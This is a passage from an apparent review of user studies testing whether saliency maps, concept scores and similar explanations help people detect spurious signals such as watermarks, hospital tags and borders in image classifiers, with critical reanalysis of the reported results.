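A fair test should include a sound model that is given the same suspicious signal but doesn't use it, because saliency maps may highlight the signal whether or not a model uses it, as they did with Clark and colleagues' watermark.

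*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with two image classifiers, one trained to use a thick black border around photographs and one that did not use it. The researchers computed explanations of both classifiers on photographs with the border. They told crowd workers about the border and asked them to judge from the explanation whether the border had affected the network's prediction. Five groups of 25 workers each saw a different type of explanation: Integrated Gradients, SHAP, Grad-CAM, LRP or the researchers' own method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP).

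CRP builds on LRP, but produces a separate map for each internal feature instead of a single combined map. Each map traces the share of the class score that passes through that feature. Next to each map, the software shows snippets from other photographs in which the same feature contributed strongly. If a feature responds to dark borders, the snippets should show this.

The following table gives the results for three of the groups. The last column applies the formula for d′ to the average rates:

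| Explanation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 27.4% | 1.83 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 47.4% | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 50.3% | 0.09 |

Workers gave significantly more correct answers with CRP than with any of the other four methods, and Grad-CAM came second. Workers who used Grad-CAM had a fairly high hit rate, but they also blamed the border almost half of the time when it had no influence. With Integrated Gradients, workers were about as accurate as if they had guessed. In all five groups, workers were better at detecting the border's influence than at ruling it out, possibly because people who have just heard about a suspicious border tend to conclude that it has an influence.

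Workers could not tell how well they were doing. Those with Integrated Gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, just ahead of those with CRP at about 76%. CRP worked best, but workers rated it the least clear and the fine-grained maps of Integrated Gradients and LRP the clearest. An organisation that chose explanations by user preference might well have rejected CRP.

The test suits CRP in some ways, because a border is easy to recognise in a row of snippets, whereas subtler features can be hard to name even with examples. The paper's supplement shows explanations of a koala and a lampshade that the researchers found hard to interpret. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from splitting the map by feature and how much from the snippets.

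More importantly, the workers had been warned what the fault might be and where it would appear, so the experiment measured whether they could confirm or rule out a suspected fault, not whether they could discover one. They were not asked whether they would reject the network. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this prior knowledge may have affected the result, and a separate 2022 study tested such warnings experimentally.

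### Faces trained in one pose

Many faults, such as those caused by a lack of variety in the training data, have no location in the picture, unlike snow, highways and borders. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025), in *Do explanations expose bias?*, planted a fault of this kind in face-recognition networks. They trained a fair network on a balanced set of synthetic faces. In the training data for one biased network, all the dark-skinned faces looked straight at the camera, and in the data for another, all the light-skinned ones did.

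Forty participants each completed 32 trials comparing LRP maps from these networks. When the fair network was paired with the one trained on frontal dark-skinned faces, participants chose the fair network 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance (p = 0.36). When it was paired with the one trained on frontal light-skinned faces, they chose the biased network 58.1% of the time (p = 0.005). Their confidence did not consistently reflect which network was fair.

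Because participants had to pick one of two networks, general suspicion could not raise their scores. Their near-chance scores are therefore fairly direct evidence that they could not see this bias in the maps. The preference for a biased network is less certain, because the p-value appears to treat every choice as independent although each participant made many. People who consistently favored one kind of map could produce a small preference in either direction.

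One likely reason the maps failed is that no region of a picture corresponds to the photographs missing from the training data. A network trained on too few side views of dark-skinned people may still use the eyes, nose and mouth, but less reliably when the head is turned. Comparing the networks' error rates for each skin tone and pose would test for the bias more directly. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that pixel-level maps alone do not reliably expose training bias and can mislead people without expertise.

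### From an odd map to a rejected model

The experiments asked for different kinds of judgment, so their success rates are not comparable:

| | Noticing an odd map | Naming the fault | Rejecting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues, wolves and huskies | Not measured separately | Yes, in the students' own words | Yes, as a loss of trust |
| Adebayo and colleagues | Yes, mostly through prepared answers | No | Yes, as readiness for sale |
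| Achtibat and colleagues | No, workers knew about the border | No, workers confirmed or ruled out a named fault | No |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | No | No | Only as a choice between two models |

Before recruiting people, Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on simulated reviewers, who had to choose the better of two text classifiers. The simulated reviewers recognised every artificial feature that appeared in an explanation, then picked the classifier that relied on such features in fewer of its predictions. People review less mechanically. In the dog-breed experiment, most participants noticed that the spurious network's maps were odd, but not all of those who noticed rejected the network.

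Some of this reluctance is reasonable. A tester who sees a correct answer next to an odd map has to decide whether to doubt the network or the map, and maps are often unfaithful. Naming the fault would help. If testers suspect that the network relies on the highway in the image to identify pugs, they can easily check by showing it a pug on a lawn. Testers who have only a vague sense that the map looks wrong don't know what to test or what a developer should repair.

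Even a correctly identified fault may not justify rejecting the model. In another part of their paper, Achtibat and colleagues examined a widely used network that responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. They switched off the 20 internal features most relevant to the watermark, one after another, and recorded how the network's confidence changed. The features helped, but the network could still recognise the safe without them. One of these features also responded to a puma's whiskers and to spiders' webs, so removing it altogether could have made the network worse at recognising those. The map correctly showed that the watermark contributed to the answer, but the researchers had to alter the network to find out whether the answer depended on it.

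## Experiments on warning reviewers what to look for

Every worker in the border experiment knew in advance which fault to expect, so the experiment could not measure how much the warning helped. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of a warning in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They warned some reviewers about possible spurious signals, gave others no warning, and asked both groups whether they would recommend a network for use. The task was based on the 2020 dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, but some participants saw no explanation. The researchers also measured, without participants, how much the maps of faulty and sound networks differ.

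### Networks with a measured fault

The researchers used hand X-rays from five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They created a fault by adding a signal to the training images of one class ("pre-puberty" for the hand X-rays). The signal was a hospital tag with the letters "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

A network trained on such images may or may not have learned to use the signal. To find out, the researchers took images that lacked the signal and that the network did not assign to the chosen class. They added the signal and counted how often the answer changed to that class. They call the result the spurious score:

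$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + \text{signal}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. Suppose a network assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 180 of these answers to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9.

A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and as sound only if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. These cut-offs excluded networks that relied only partly on a signal, such as the one that used a watermark to recognise a safe but could manage without it. Partial reliance is probably harder to spot, so the experiment tested reviewers on comparatively clear cases. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that their sound networks could have relied on other spurious signals in the data. If a reviewer rightly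 distrusted such a network, the experiment would have counted this as a mistake.

### How much the maps differ

To compare maps, the researchers used the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look. They interpreted 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. Unrelated photographs scored below 0.005. The following table shows their three measures, with the results for plain gradient maps of hand X-rays and the tag as the signal:

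| Measure | Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty network's map of a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map that highlights only the tag | 0.65 |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and the sound network's maps of an untagged X-ray | 0.37 |
| False alarm | The faulty and the sound network's maps of a tagged X-ray | 0.51 |

A high value is good for the known-signal measure, because it means the map points to the tag, but bad for the other two. If both networks produce the same map of an untagged X-ray, a reviewer cannot detect the fault from the map. If they produce the same map of a tagged X-ray, a reviewer may suspect the sound network too.

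The cause-for-concern values do not support Adebayo and colleagues' conclusion that the maps fail to reveal a tag or stripe the reviewer doesn't know about. On their own scale, 0.37 is weak similarity, which means the maps of the two networks looked rather different even when the image had no tag. The values for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were between 0.32 and 0.42 for all three image collections. Only Guided Backpropagation, with values from 0.64 to 0.75, fits the conclusion, and its maps had also hardly changed in the 2018 re-initialisation test.

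The conclusion may still be correct for reasons this measure leaves out. Two sound networks may also produce maps that differ this much because their training started from different random weights. The researchers trained five networks of each kind but do not report how similar the sound networks' maps were to one another. A reviewer also usually has only one network, and so has no second map to compare.

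Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, included this baseline. They trained 12 sound networks that differed only in their random starting point. For each suspect network, they calculated:

$$\text{anomaly score} = \frac{\text{average distance from the suspect's map to the sound networks' maps}}{\text{average distance among the sound networks' maps}}$$

A suspect network counted as detected if its average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every sound network. Four suspects had been trained on photographs, 10% to 100% of which had a class number printed in the bottom right corner. Integrated Gradients detected all four, Guided Backpropagation two and Grad-CAM one. None of the methods detected the networks trained without a particular class, or the one trained on photographs with blurred faces.

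The 50 photographs came from a standard test set and had no printed numbers in them. So with at least some attribution methods, a map can be unusual even when the image lacks the spurious signal. But the distance was a computed estimate of how different two pictures look to people, and nobody tried to find the fault by looking at the maps.

The cause-for-concern measure also can barely distinguish a perfect explanation from a useless one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) tested it with artificial heatmaps for images of simple shapes. The ideal heatmaps showed exactly what each network relied on, and the random ones contained only noise. The ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and the random ones 0.996.

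The false-alarm measure is also hard to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues point out that its values are usually higher than the cause-for-concern values, and infer that maps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to reveal an unknown fault. But the two measures use different images, and neither counts how often anyone would raise an alarm. A variant of the measure is more informative. It compares the sound network's map of a tagged image with the ideal map that highlights only the tag. For gradient maps, the similarity to this ideal map was:

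| | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Sound network | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The sound network's maps came almost as close to highlighting only the tag as the faulty network's did, and for dogs they came closer. Shared dark areas in the maps may explain some of this similarity. Still, the result agrees with the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, in which conspicuous marks stood out whether or not the network had learned to use them. A reviewer who rejects every network whose map highlights the tag would probably reject many sound ones.

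For the blurred background, the known-signal values were much lower, between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and collections. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reliably show that a network relies on blur, even when the reviewer knows about it. But another table in the appendix gives 0.70 for what appears to be the same comparison with gradient maps of hand X-rays, while the main results give 0.21. If the higher value is correct, those maps did highlight the background, but a reader still could not tell from them whether the network had responded to the blur or to something else in the background.

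### Two hundred reviewers

The human study had 200 participants, whom the researchers assigned at random to one of two groups. They told one group explicitly about potential spurious signals and told the other nothing. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. They judged sound and faulty networks with one of four kinds of support:

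- **No explanation.** Participants saw only the network's answers.
- **SmoothGrad.** They also saw saliency maps.
- **Concept scores.** These came from the method that Kim and colleagues proposed as an alternative to saliency maps and tested in their caption experiment. A developer collects images that show a concept, such as floppy ears. The software finds the direction in the network's activity that distinguishes these images from others, and measures how strongly the class score responds to changes in that direction. The result is a score for each named concept.
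- **Influence ranking.** This lists the training images that most affected the network's error on the image in question.

The median ratings were as follows. An asterisk marks the results that the paper reports as statistically significant, apparently in comparison with no explanation:

| | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
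| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influence ranking | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |

The warning changed only three of the eight median ratings, each by one point. Among people with concept scores, the faulty network's rating fell from 3 to 2, but the sound network's also fell, from 4 to 3. The sound network's rating also fell among people without an explanation.

The paper reports that concept scores were the only explanation with which warned people rejected the faulty network. Yet the median ratings of the sound and faulty networks differed by one point with or without the warning. This is what one would expect if the warning made people more suspicious of every network without helping them tell the two apart. However, a median on a five-point scale is coarse and could hide a real improvement.

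With SmoothGrad, the warning changed neither median, possibly because of the maps. In the similarity measurements for dogs and the tag, SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 against the ideal map for the faulty network and 0.73 for the sound one. If the maps in the human study were similar, a person who knew about the tag would have seen it highlighted in the maps for both networks.

Oddly, warned participants who saw no explanation gave the faulty network a higher median rating than the sound one. This may be chance, or the signal may have made the faulty network look better by helping it give correct answers.

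The published results are too sparse to settle such questions, since the appendix has a box plot of the ratings but no means or test statistics. The faulty network's median rating was 3 among people who saw the influence ranking and 4 among people who saw no explanation, both with and without the warning. Yet the paper marks only the result without the warning as significant, so the ratings must have differed in ways that the medians do not show.

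Only some of the participants were practitioners, although the paper describes the whole group that way. Thirty were machine-learning researchers, 21 were practitioners and another 50 reported major familiarity with the field. Of the rest, 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. The table combines all these groups, so it does not show whether experienced reviewers benefited more from the warning.

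### Did the explanations help?

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led unwarned participants to conclusively reject the faulty network. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies on saliency maps, Müller (2024) counts the same experiment as evidence that the maps help people detect biased models.

Müller and Adebayo's team disagree because they use different criteria. Adebayo's team asks whether people rejected the network. They give no cut-off, but their conclusion is consistent with counting only a median below 3, the middle of the scale, as a rejection. Müller asks whether people were less willing to recommend the faulty network with a map than without one. For unwarned participants, the median was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 without an explanation, so the map helped by this criterion. Müller also notes that participants did not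 fully reject the network.

Both criteria can mislead. Someone who rates every network 2 would meet the first by rejecting every faulty network, without detecting any faults. The influence ranking appears helpful by the second criterion, because unwarned participants who saw it rated the faulty network one point lower than people without an explanation. But they also rated the sound network one point lower.

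A better test is whether people rate the sound network higher than the faulty one, and whether an explanation widens the difference. Among unwarned participants, the medians differed by one point with SmoothGrad and with concept scores, and were equal with the influence ranking and with no explanation. By this test, the saliency maps helped unwarned reviewers, and the paper's title is too pessimistic about them. But they offered little protection, since the median rating was 3 for a network with a spurious score above 0.85.

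Müller also writes that people were more likely to recommend a normal network when they saw saliency maps. The medians support this only for warned participants, whose median rating of the normal network was 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 without an explanation. Among unwarned participants, the median was 4 in both cases.

The medians give only rough limits on hit rates and false-alarm rates. If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as flagging a network, warned participants with concept scores flagged the faulty network at least half of the time, because their median rating was 2. The hit rate was at most half in every other condition, and the false-alarm rate was at most half in all conditions. These limits are too wide to calculate d′, which measures how well a group distinguished the two networks.

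### Why an unknown fault is harder to find

A reviewer who doesn't know about a fault may never look at an image that would reveal it. A saliency map can show reliance on a tag only if the image contains the tag and the reviewer requests the map for the class that the network associates with the tag. A map for "post-puberty" may show nothing unusual even if the tag leads the network to answer "pre-puberty" in other cases.

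If 2% of a hospital's X-rays have a tag, a reviewer who examines 20 at random has a 67% chance of seeing no tags. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would have to examine about 150. If the test images come from a hospital that prints no tags, examining more of them does not help. A reviewer who suspects the tag can deliberately choose a tagged X-ray, or paste a tag onto an ordinary one.

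The other explanations have the same limitation. Concept scores cover only the concepts someone chose to test. For hand X-rays, the researchers chose the bones and joints that radiologists examine, and added the spurious signals because they knew about them. When they compared only the scores for bones and joints, they found no significant difference between the faulty and sound networks. A developer who had not thought of the tag would have had no reason to test for it.

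An influence ranking can falsely reassure a reviewer. If a network uses the tag to recognise pre-puberty hands, the top-ranked training images for a tagged hand will be other pre-puberty hands with tags. The reviewer may conclude that the network has learned what such hands look like. In the experiment, the share of top-ranked images from the correct class rose when the network was faulty. To find the fault, the reviewer would have to choose a tagged image and notice that all the top-ranked images also have tags.

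Software could suggest concepts that nobody has thought of. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method called ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts. In their test, its segmentation step isolated the tag in only 25% of the images, and it was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

Cardozo and colleagues, however, found that maps can contain evidence of a fault that people are unlikely to see. For each type of spurious signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on computer-generated images of simple shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from an Integrated Gradients map which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on maps from networks it had not seen before. The signal in the following results was a small square in the top left corner, and none of the test images in the table contained it:

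| Images without the square | First collection of shapes | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| From the class that had the square in training | 84% | 100% |
| From other classes | 59% | 100% |

Guessing would give 50%. In the second collection, the classifier identified every faulty network, even though the researchers saw nothing in maps from the other classes that would alert a person. In the first collection, images from the affected class were much more revealing. This suggests that unwarned reviewers should look at maps for every class, not just for a few random images.

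But the classifier, unlike an unwarned reviewer, was trained on maps of 140 networks labeled by whether they relied on the square. It therefore learned what this particular fault looks like, although Cardozo and colleagues describe the method as a test for unknown signals. The result shows that the maps contained information about this fault, but not that a person, or even software, could find a new kind of fault. The images were also far simpler than X-rays.

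Adebayo's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, likewise finds that the attribution methods in its summary are effective only for spurious signals that are already known. It also proposes a different approach, in which an expert marks the relevant features in a small set of images and the software adjusts the network to agree with the expert. The expert does not have to guess the fault, although someone still has to choose the images.

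When the reviewer knows the signal, another test is often better than a saliency map. The spurious score requires only the network's answers before and after someone adds the tag, and it directly measures whether the tag changes the answer. A map that highlights the tag does not establish this. Maps are therefore most reliable for faults that developers can test without them. They could be more valuable for suggesting faults that nobody has thought of, but the evidence for them is weakest there.

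### What else a warning changes

Warning reviewers that a network may rely on a hospital tag helps them know where to look, but it may also make them think that faults are common. The 2022 study compared one kind of warning with none, so it cannot separate these effects. Adding a third group that received only a general warning, such as that some of the networks are defective, would show how much of the change comes from suspicion alone.

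Expecting more faults can be reasonable. Suppose a certain odd-looking map is three times as common among faulty networks as among sound ones. If half of all networks are faulty, a network with that map has a 75% chance of being faulty. If only one network in 20 is faulty, the chance is about 14%. The same map may therefore justify rejecting a network in an experiment but only a further check in ordinary use.

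Detection rates alone cannot show which effect a warning had. The radiologists who knew which type of lesion to look for found more of them, but all 60 patients had lesions, so we cannot tell whether the instruction would also have increased false findings. The border experiment included a sound network but no unwarned group, so it cannot show whether the warning raised the workers' hit rates, their false-alarm rates or both.

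A specific warning might also narrow what reviewers look for, as the three hypotheses did for the students who missed the gorilla in their data. A reviewer who expects a tag might check the corners of a few X-rays, find nothing highlighted and approve a network that relies on a blurred background. To test this, researchers would have to warn people about one fault and show them a network with another. The 2022 study did not include this case. Its 16 conditions combined four kinds of support, two networks, and a warning or no warning.

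## Interviews and observation of developers at work

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the model, the images and the question, but developers who check a model at work choose these themselves, often use several tools at once, and can stop whenever they like. Interviews and observed work sessions can show what developers want from a map, which images they pick and where they give up. For example, Hohman and colleagues (2019) gave professional data scientists an interactive tool called Gamut and found that the data scientists interpreted models for different reasons and adapted their explanations to different audiences.

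Interviews and observation cannot show how often developers are right about their own models, because nobody knows how many faults they missed. In three of the studies below, researchers planted faults to see what people overlooked, but no study measured how often people would suspect faults in a sound model. The groups interviewed or watched were also small, with 5 to 18 people each.

### One developer's path

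For *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed five developers of image networks. They illustrated the developers' difficulties with an invented engineer, Sarah, whose dog classifier is not accurate enough to release. She computes saliency maps for a few right and wrong answers and notices that some highlight balls and dog treats. To see whether this recurs, she writes code to produce maps for all her images, looks through them one by one, and collects similar images for further tests. She then wonders whether the network also relies on objects she hasn't thought of. Finally, she has to find a way to change the network.

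Real developers can leave this path at every step, beginning with the choice of images.

### Which maps developers look at

One interviewee wanted to check the map for every image, but displaying many maps at once took extra programming. He usually looked only at images from a class with poor accuracy, or at even fewer. Another, whose network had more than 4,000 classes, considered just a few major ones. A third interviewee's team had built its own website for uploading images and discussing the maps.

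People also look mainly at mistakes when the maps have already been made for them. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 people with machine-learning experience examine a network that recognised ten species of birds. Each session lasted an hour, and participants said aloud what they were doing. In the scenario, a former intern had built the network, and participants had to decide whether a company could release it and what to improve.

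The researchers had planted faults through their choice of training photographs. Gila woodpeckers always appeared with a cactus, and no other bird did. The network also learned to recognise hooded mergansers by the water around them, and pine grosbeaks by the males' red colour, although the females are yellow. Participants had SmoothGrad maps, a table of the network's mistakes, and notes on how experts identify each bird. They also had lists of the features the maps highlighted most often for each species, which the researchers had compiled with crowd workers' help.

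Most participants started with the table and investigated mistakes. They generally did not consider that the network could depend on the wrong feature for a species it classified accurately until the researchers prompted them, though some found such a fault by chance while investigating a mistake. Starting with mistakes can miss spurious signals, because the evidence is in the maps of correct answers. For example, water helps the network recognise mergansers as long as they are on water.

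Five participants used the feature lists to get an overview of what the network had learned for each species, and quickly spotted "cactus" and "water" as odd reasons for identifying a bird. A list can cover hundreds of photographs, including those the network classified correctly, whereas someone viewing saliency maps one at a time has to choose which are worth opening.

Participants found 3.5 faults on average, with some prompting from the researchers, who brought up four specific failures after participants had explored on their own. A fault counted in full only if the participant also proposed a sensible remedy, and as half if they only described it. The paper's plots leave out three experienced participants who found fewer than two faults, because their idea of debugging did not fit the tool.

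### What a correct answer seems to prove

Participants often judged a map by whether the network had classified the photograph correctly. When it had, they wrongly assumed that the highlighted features were the ones the network should use. This led them to dismiss whatever the maps highlighted in misclassified photographs.

Suppose the network correctly names one gila woodpecker and the map highlights the cactus, but it misnames another and the map highlights the wings. A participant who judges the highlighted features by whether the network's answer was correct will conclude that the network should use cacti and ignore wings. A developer who followed this advice would strengthen the network's reliance on a spurious signal and weaken its reliance on a feature that helps to identify birds.

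Participants reconsidered the possible faults when the researchers warned them about the assumption. Müller cites the sessions as evidence that saliency maps can mislead people about which features are relevant. However, Balayn and colleagues do not report how many participants made this mistake, and the study had no comparison group without maps.

### Stopping after the first problem

Some participants formed a hypothesis from very few images, did not check it, and then proposed a fix for a fault the network did not have. One participant decided after a few images that the network relied too much on colour for most species. This was partly true, since colour was one of the planted problems. The participant then looked at other species, found colour highlighted too, and took this as proof. They never worked out which colours caused trouble for which species, or looked for other faults.

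Balayn and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. The students who missed the gorilla in their data while testing three hypotheses made a similar mistake, but researchers had given them those hypotheses, whereas this participant came up with one alone. Only one of the 18 participants clearly behaved this way, so the study shows that confirmation bias can lead someone to stop searching, but not how often it does.

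Developers may also stop early because they have no rule for how many odd maps are enough to indicate a real pattern. Sun and colleagues' interviewees often relied on a "gut feeling" to decide whether a few strange maps were just noise. One compared using maps to cherry-picking, because some examples can't establish whether a problem will recur. Another wanted a measure of how much the cases he had found mattered in the whole dataset.

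Having more kinds of explanation may encourage people to check their suspicions. In preparatory interviews for the bird study, participants had fewer explanations and most didn't check. With the full tool, participants typically formed a suspicion from a few maps, then checked it against more maps or the feature lists. But the interviews differed from the sessions with the full tool in many other ways, so the extra explanations may not be the reason.

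Few of the 18 participants questioned the explanations themselves. Only two asked how the software computed the maps, and none considered that some highlighted pixels might be noise. One participant who did have doubts correctly realised that a feature may separate two species without mattering much for the other eight. This person then worried so much about creating new faults while correcting old ones that the tool still provided little insight.

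### Too much trust in the tool

The best-known study of this kind of trust concerns tables of data, not images. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and then surveyed 197. Each of the 11 used one of two published tools to examine a model that predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The tools draw charts of how each column of the table, such as age or education, affects the prediction. Like saliency maps, these charts present scores for a model's inputs as a picture.

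The researchers built common data problems into the task and asked questions related to each of them. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, as careless software might do with missing values. This produced a conspicuous spike in the predictions at 38. The participants noticed the problems as follows:

| Problem | Noticed by |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might be out of date | 10 of 11 |
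| Twenty mistakes are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| The average age stood in for missing ages | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns contained the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were in arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |

The wording of the questions probably explains some of the differences in how many participants noticed each problem. For the problem that almost everyone noticed, the researchers asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today, which nearly gives the answer away. For the last four problems, they asked only how a column was related to income. Participants therefore knew which chart to look at but not what might be wrong with it, and most missed the problem.

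Kaur and colleagues conclude that data scientists trust such tools too much and misuse them, partly because the tools are publicly available and produce charts. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a printed tutorial. This makes it plausible that people also trust saliency maps too much, and the bird study suggests the same, but the figures in the table do not apply to images.

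### Testing a hypothesis on new inputs

Even if Sarah finds balls highlighted in another 50 maps, the network may not rely on them, as Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment showed. To test her hypothesis, she has to change the input, for example by removing the ball from a photograph or showing the network a ball without a dog.

A few people whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed while preparing their study mentioned tests of this kind, but the researchers considered such tests too complex to build into the tool. Participants could instead search the existing photographs by feature and compare the network's answers for, say, photographs with and without a cactus. Only half used the search. Searching can uncover counterexamples, but photographs with a cactus also differ from the rest in other ways, such as the light or the species, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the cactus.

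Testing should be easier with text, because a developer can type a new sentence. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) describes a tool, SAEfarer, that includes a box for doing this. The tool displays internal features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from a text classifier, with snippets of text that activate each one. It can also rank the features, for example by how often the classifier misclassifies the texts that activate them.

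Five doctoral students who research how to interpret models each tried the tool in a two-hour session. After a tutorial and some practice, they had 30 minutes to explore a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. The researchers asked them to focus on the classifier's predictions and errors and suggested that they look for surprising features. But the published results are mainly feedback on the tool. They do not include what participants opened first, a list of features that surprised them, or how many checked their findings.

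Participants complained that a feature's behaviour was hard to reproduce with test sentences, so at least some of them tried to check what it responded to. One reason for the difficulty is that the tool shows only the word that activates the feature most and a few words around it, but the rest of the article also affects the activation. A participant who copied a snippet into the test box could therefore get a different result from the one shown.

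The snippets also left out information that participants needed to recognise a fault. Some participants found features that often accompanied wrong answers, but the errors seemed reasonable. Without the whole article, they could not tell whether the classifier was wrong or the article had the wrong label. By default, the tool shows the strongest activations, which can make a feature look more specific than it is. The strongest examples for one feature were all about the Space Shuttle, but weaker ones included the word "shuttled" in an article unrelated to space.

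Even a successful test in the box shows only that a sentence activates the feature, not that the feature changes the classifier's answer. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings have the same limitation, because they reflect correlations. Finding such faults also may not require a sparse autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) achieved similar results with simpler methods when they looked for spurious correlations and poor-quality data.

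### What to do about a suspicious map

After confirming a fault, a developer still has to repair the network or decide against releasing it. Sun and colleagues write that all five interviewees found it difficult or impossible to use what they had learned from the maps to change a network, although a table in the paper lists only two with this problem. One of these two said that the maps of his network's mistakes were often "totally unreasonable", but he couldn't tell from them what was missing. The other had added training images to improve the network's performance on a class it handled badly, without much success.

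Commercial pressure also affects the decision. One interviewee said he would care less about better maps unless they came with better accuracy. Another had found that making a model fairer could increase its errors and cost his client money. In Kaur and colleagues' study, data scientists leaned towards releasing the model even after noticing something suspicious about it. Some did so even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense, although this was less common among the more experienced. Adebayo and colleagues' dog-breed study had similarly found that people who noticed an odd map did not always reject the network.

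To make repairs easier, Sun and colleagues built DeepFuse, which groups maps by the objects they highlight. A developer can mark whole groups as unreasonable and redraw the areas the network should have used. The software then retrains the network to give correct answers and produce maps that match the corrections.

Twelve people tested the tool over two days on a network that classified photographs as showing a man or a woman. The researchers had added a green star to a third of the men in the training photographs. In the photographs that participants inspected, and in those for the final test, every woman had a star and no man did. The network was 74% accurate on photographs without stars but 43.8% on the ones that participants inspected.

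All 12 participants recognised the effect of the star. But the researchers had selected people who understood that networks can rely on the wrong part of an image, and had discussed the problem with them beforehand, so the result is weak evidence about developers who haven't been warned. Half of the participants also pointed out that it is partly a matter of opinion which parts of an image a network should use.

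The retrained networks averaged 83% on the final test, compared with 79% for a network retrained without the corrections. However, they may still have been using the star. The retraining apparently used the photographs that participants had corrected, in which a star always meant a woman. A network that had learned only this new rule would have scored 100% on the final test. After the corrections, the maps highlighted people more and other objects less, which suggests an improvement, but the software had trained the networks to produce such maps. A test with stars on the men would have been more informative.

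## Experiments with pictures of a network's internal features

A saliency map doesn't show what pattern a network responded to, so developers also examine the network's internal features one at a time. Software collects inputs that make a feature respond strongly, and the developer works out what those inputs have in common. The developer has only a handful of examples, so several general rules may fit them equally well.

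### How software shows a feature

The usual way to picture a feature is to run the network on a large collection of images and display the ones that the feature responds to most strongly. If these all contain water, the viewer will probably conclude that the feature responds to water.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined features in vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches and process them together. In the early layers, a feature often responds to only one or a few patches, so a whole photograph reveals little about what the feature detects. One feature responded to L-shaped corners, but not when a corner was split across several patches. The researchers therefore showed the patches with the strongest responses along with the photographs.

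Concept snippets, like those in the border experiment by Achtibat and colleagues, use the same idea to explain a single decision.

Software can also create a synthetic image, typically by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to make the feature respond more strongly. The image can exaggerate a pattern that is hard to see in photographs, but it often looks like a strange texture.

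Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether synthetic images help people predict a unit's response. Participants saw reference images for a unit and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) gave participants the harder task of predicting how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's response. Synthetic images again had no clear advantage over natural examples. Both experiments used convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* also preferred natural examples, citing evidence that synthetic images are less effective and harder to interpret in vision transformers.

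### Splitting a network's activity into features

A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated patterns, so the examples that activate it most strongly may have nothing obvious in common. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features that are easier to interpret.

Let $e$ be the list of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one image patch. An encoder turns it into a longer list $z$, in which each entry is the strength of one feature and most entries are zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild the original numbers from the features:

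$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets many of the entries to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in the network's activity that belongs to one feature. Training minimises

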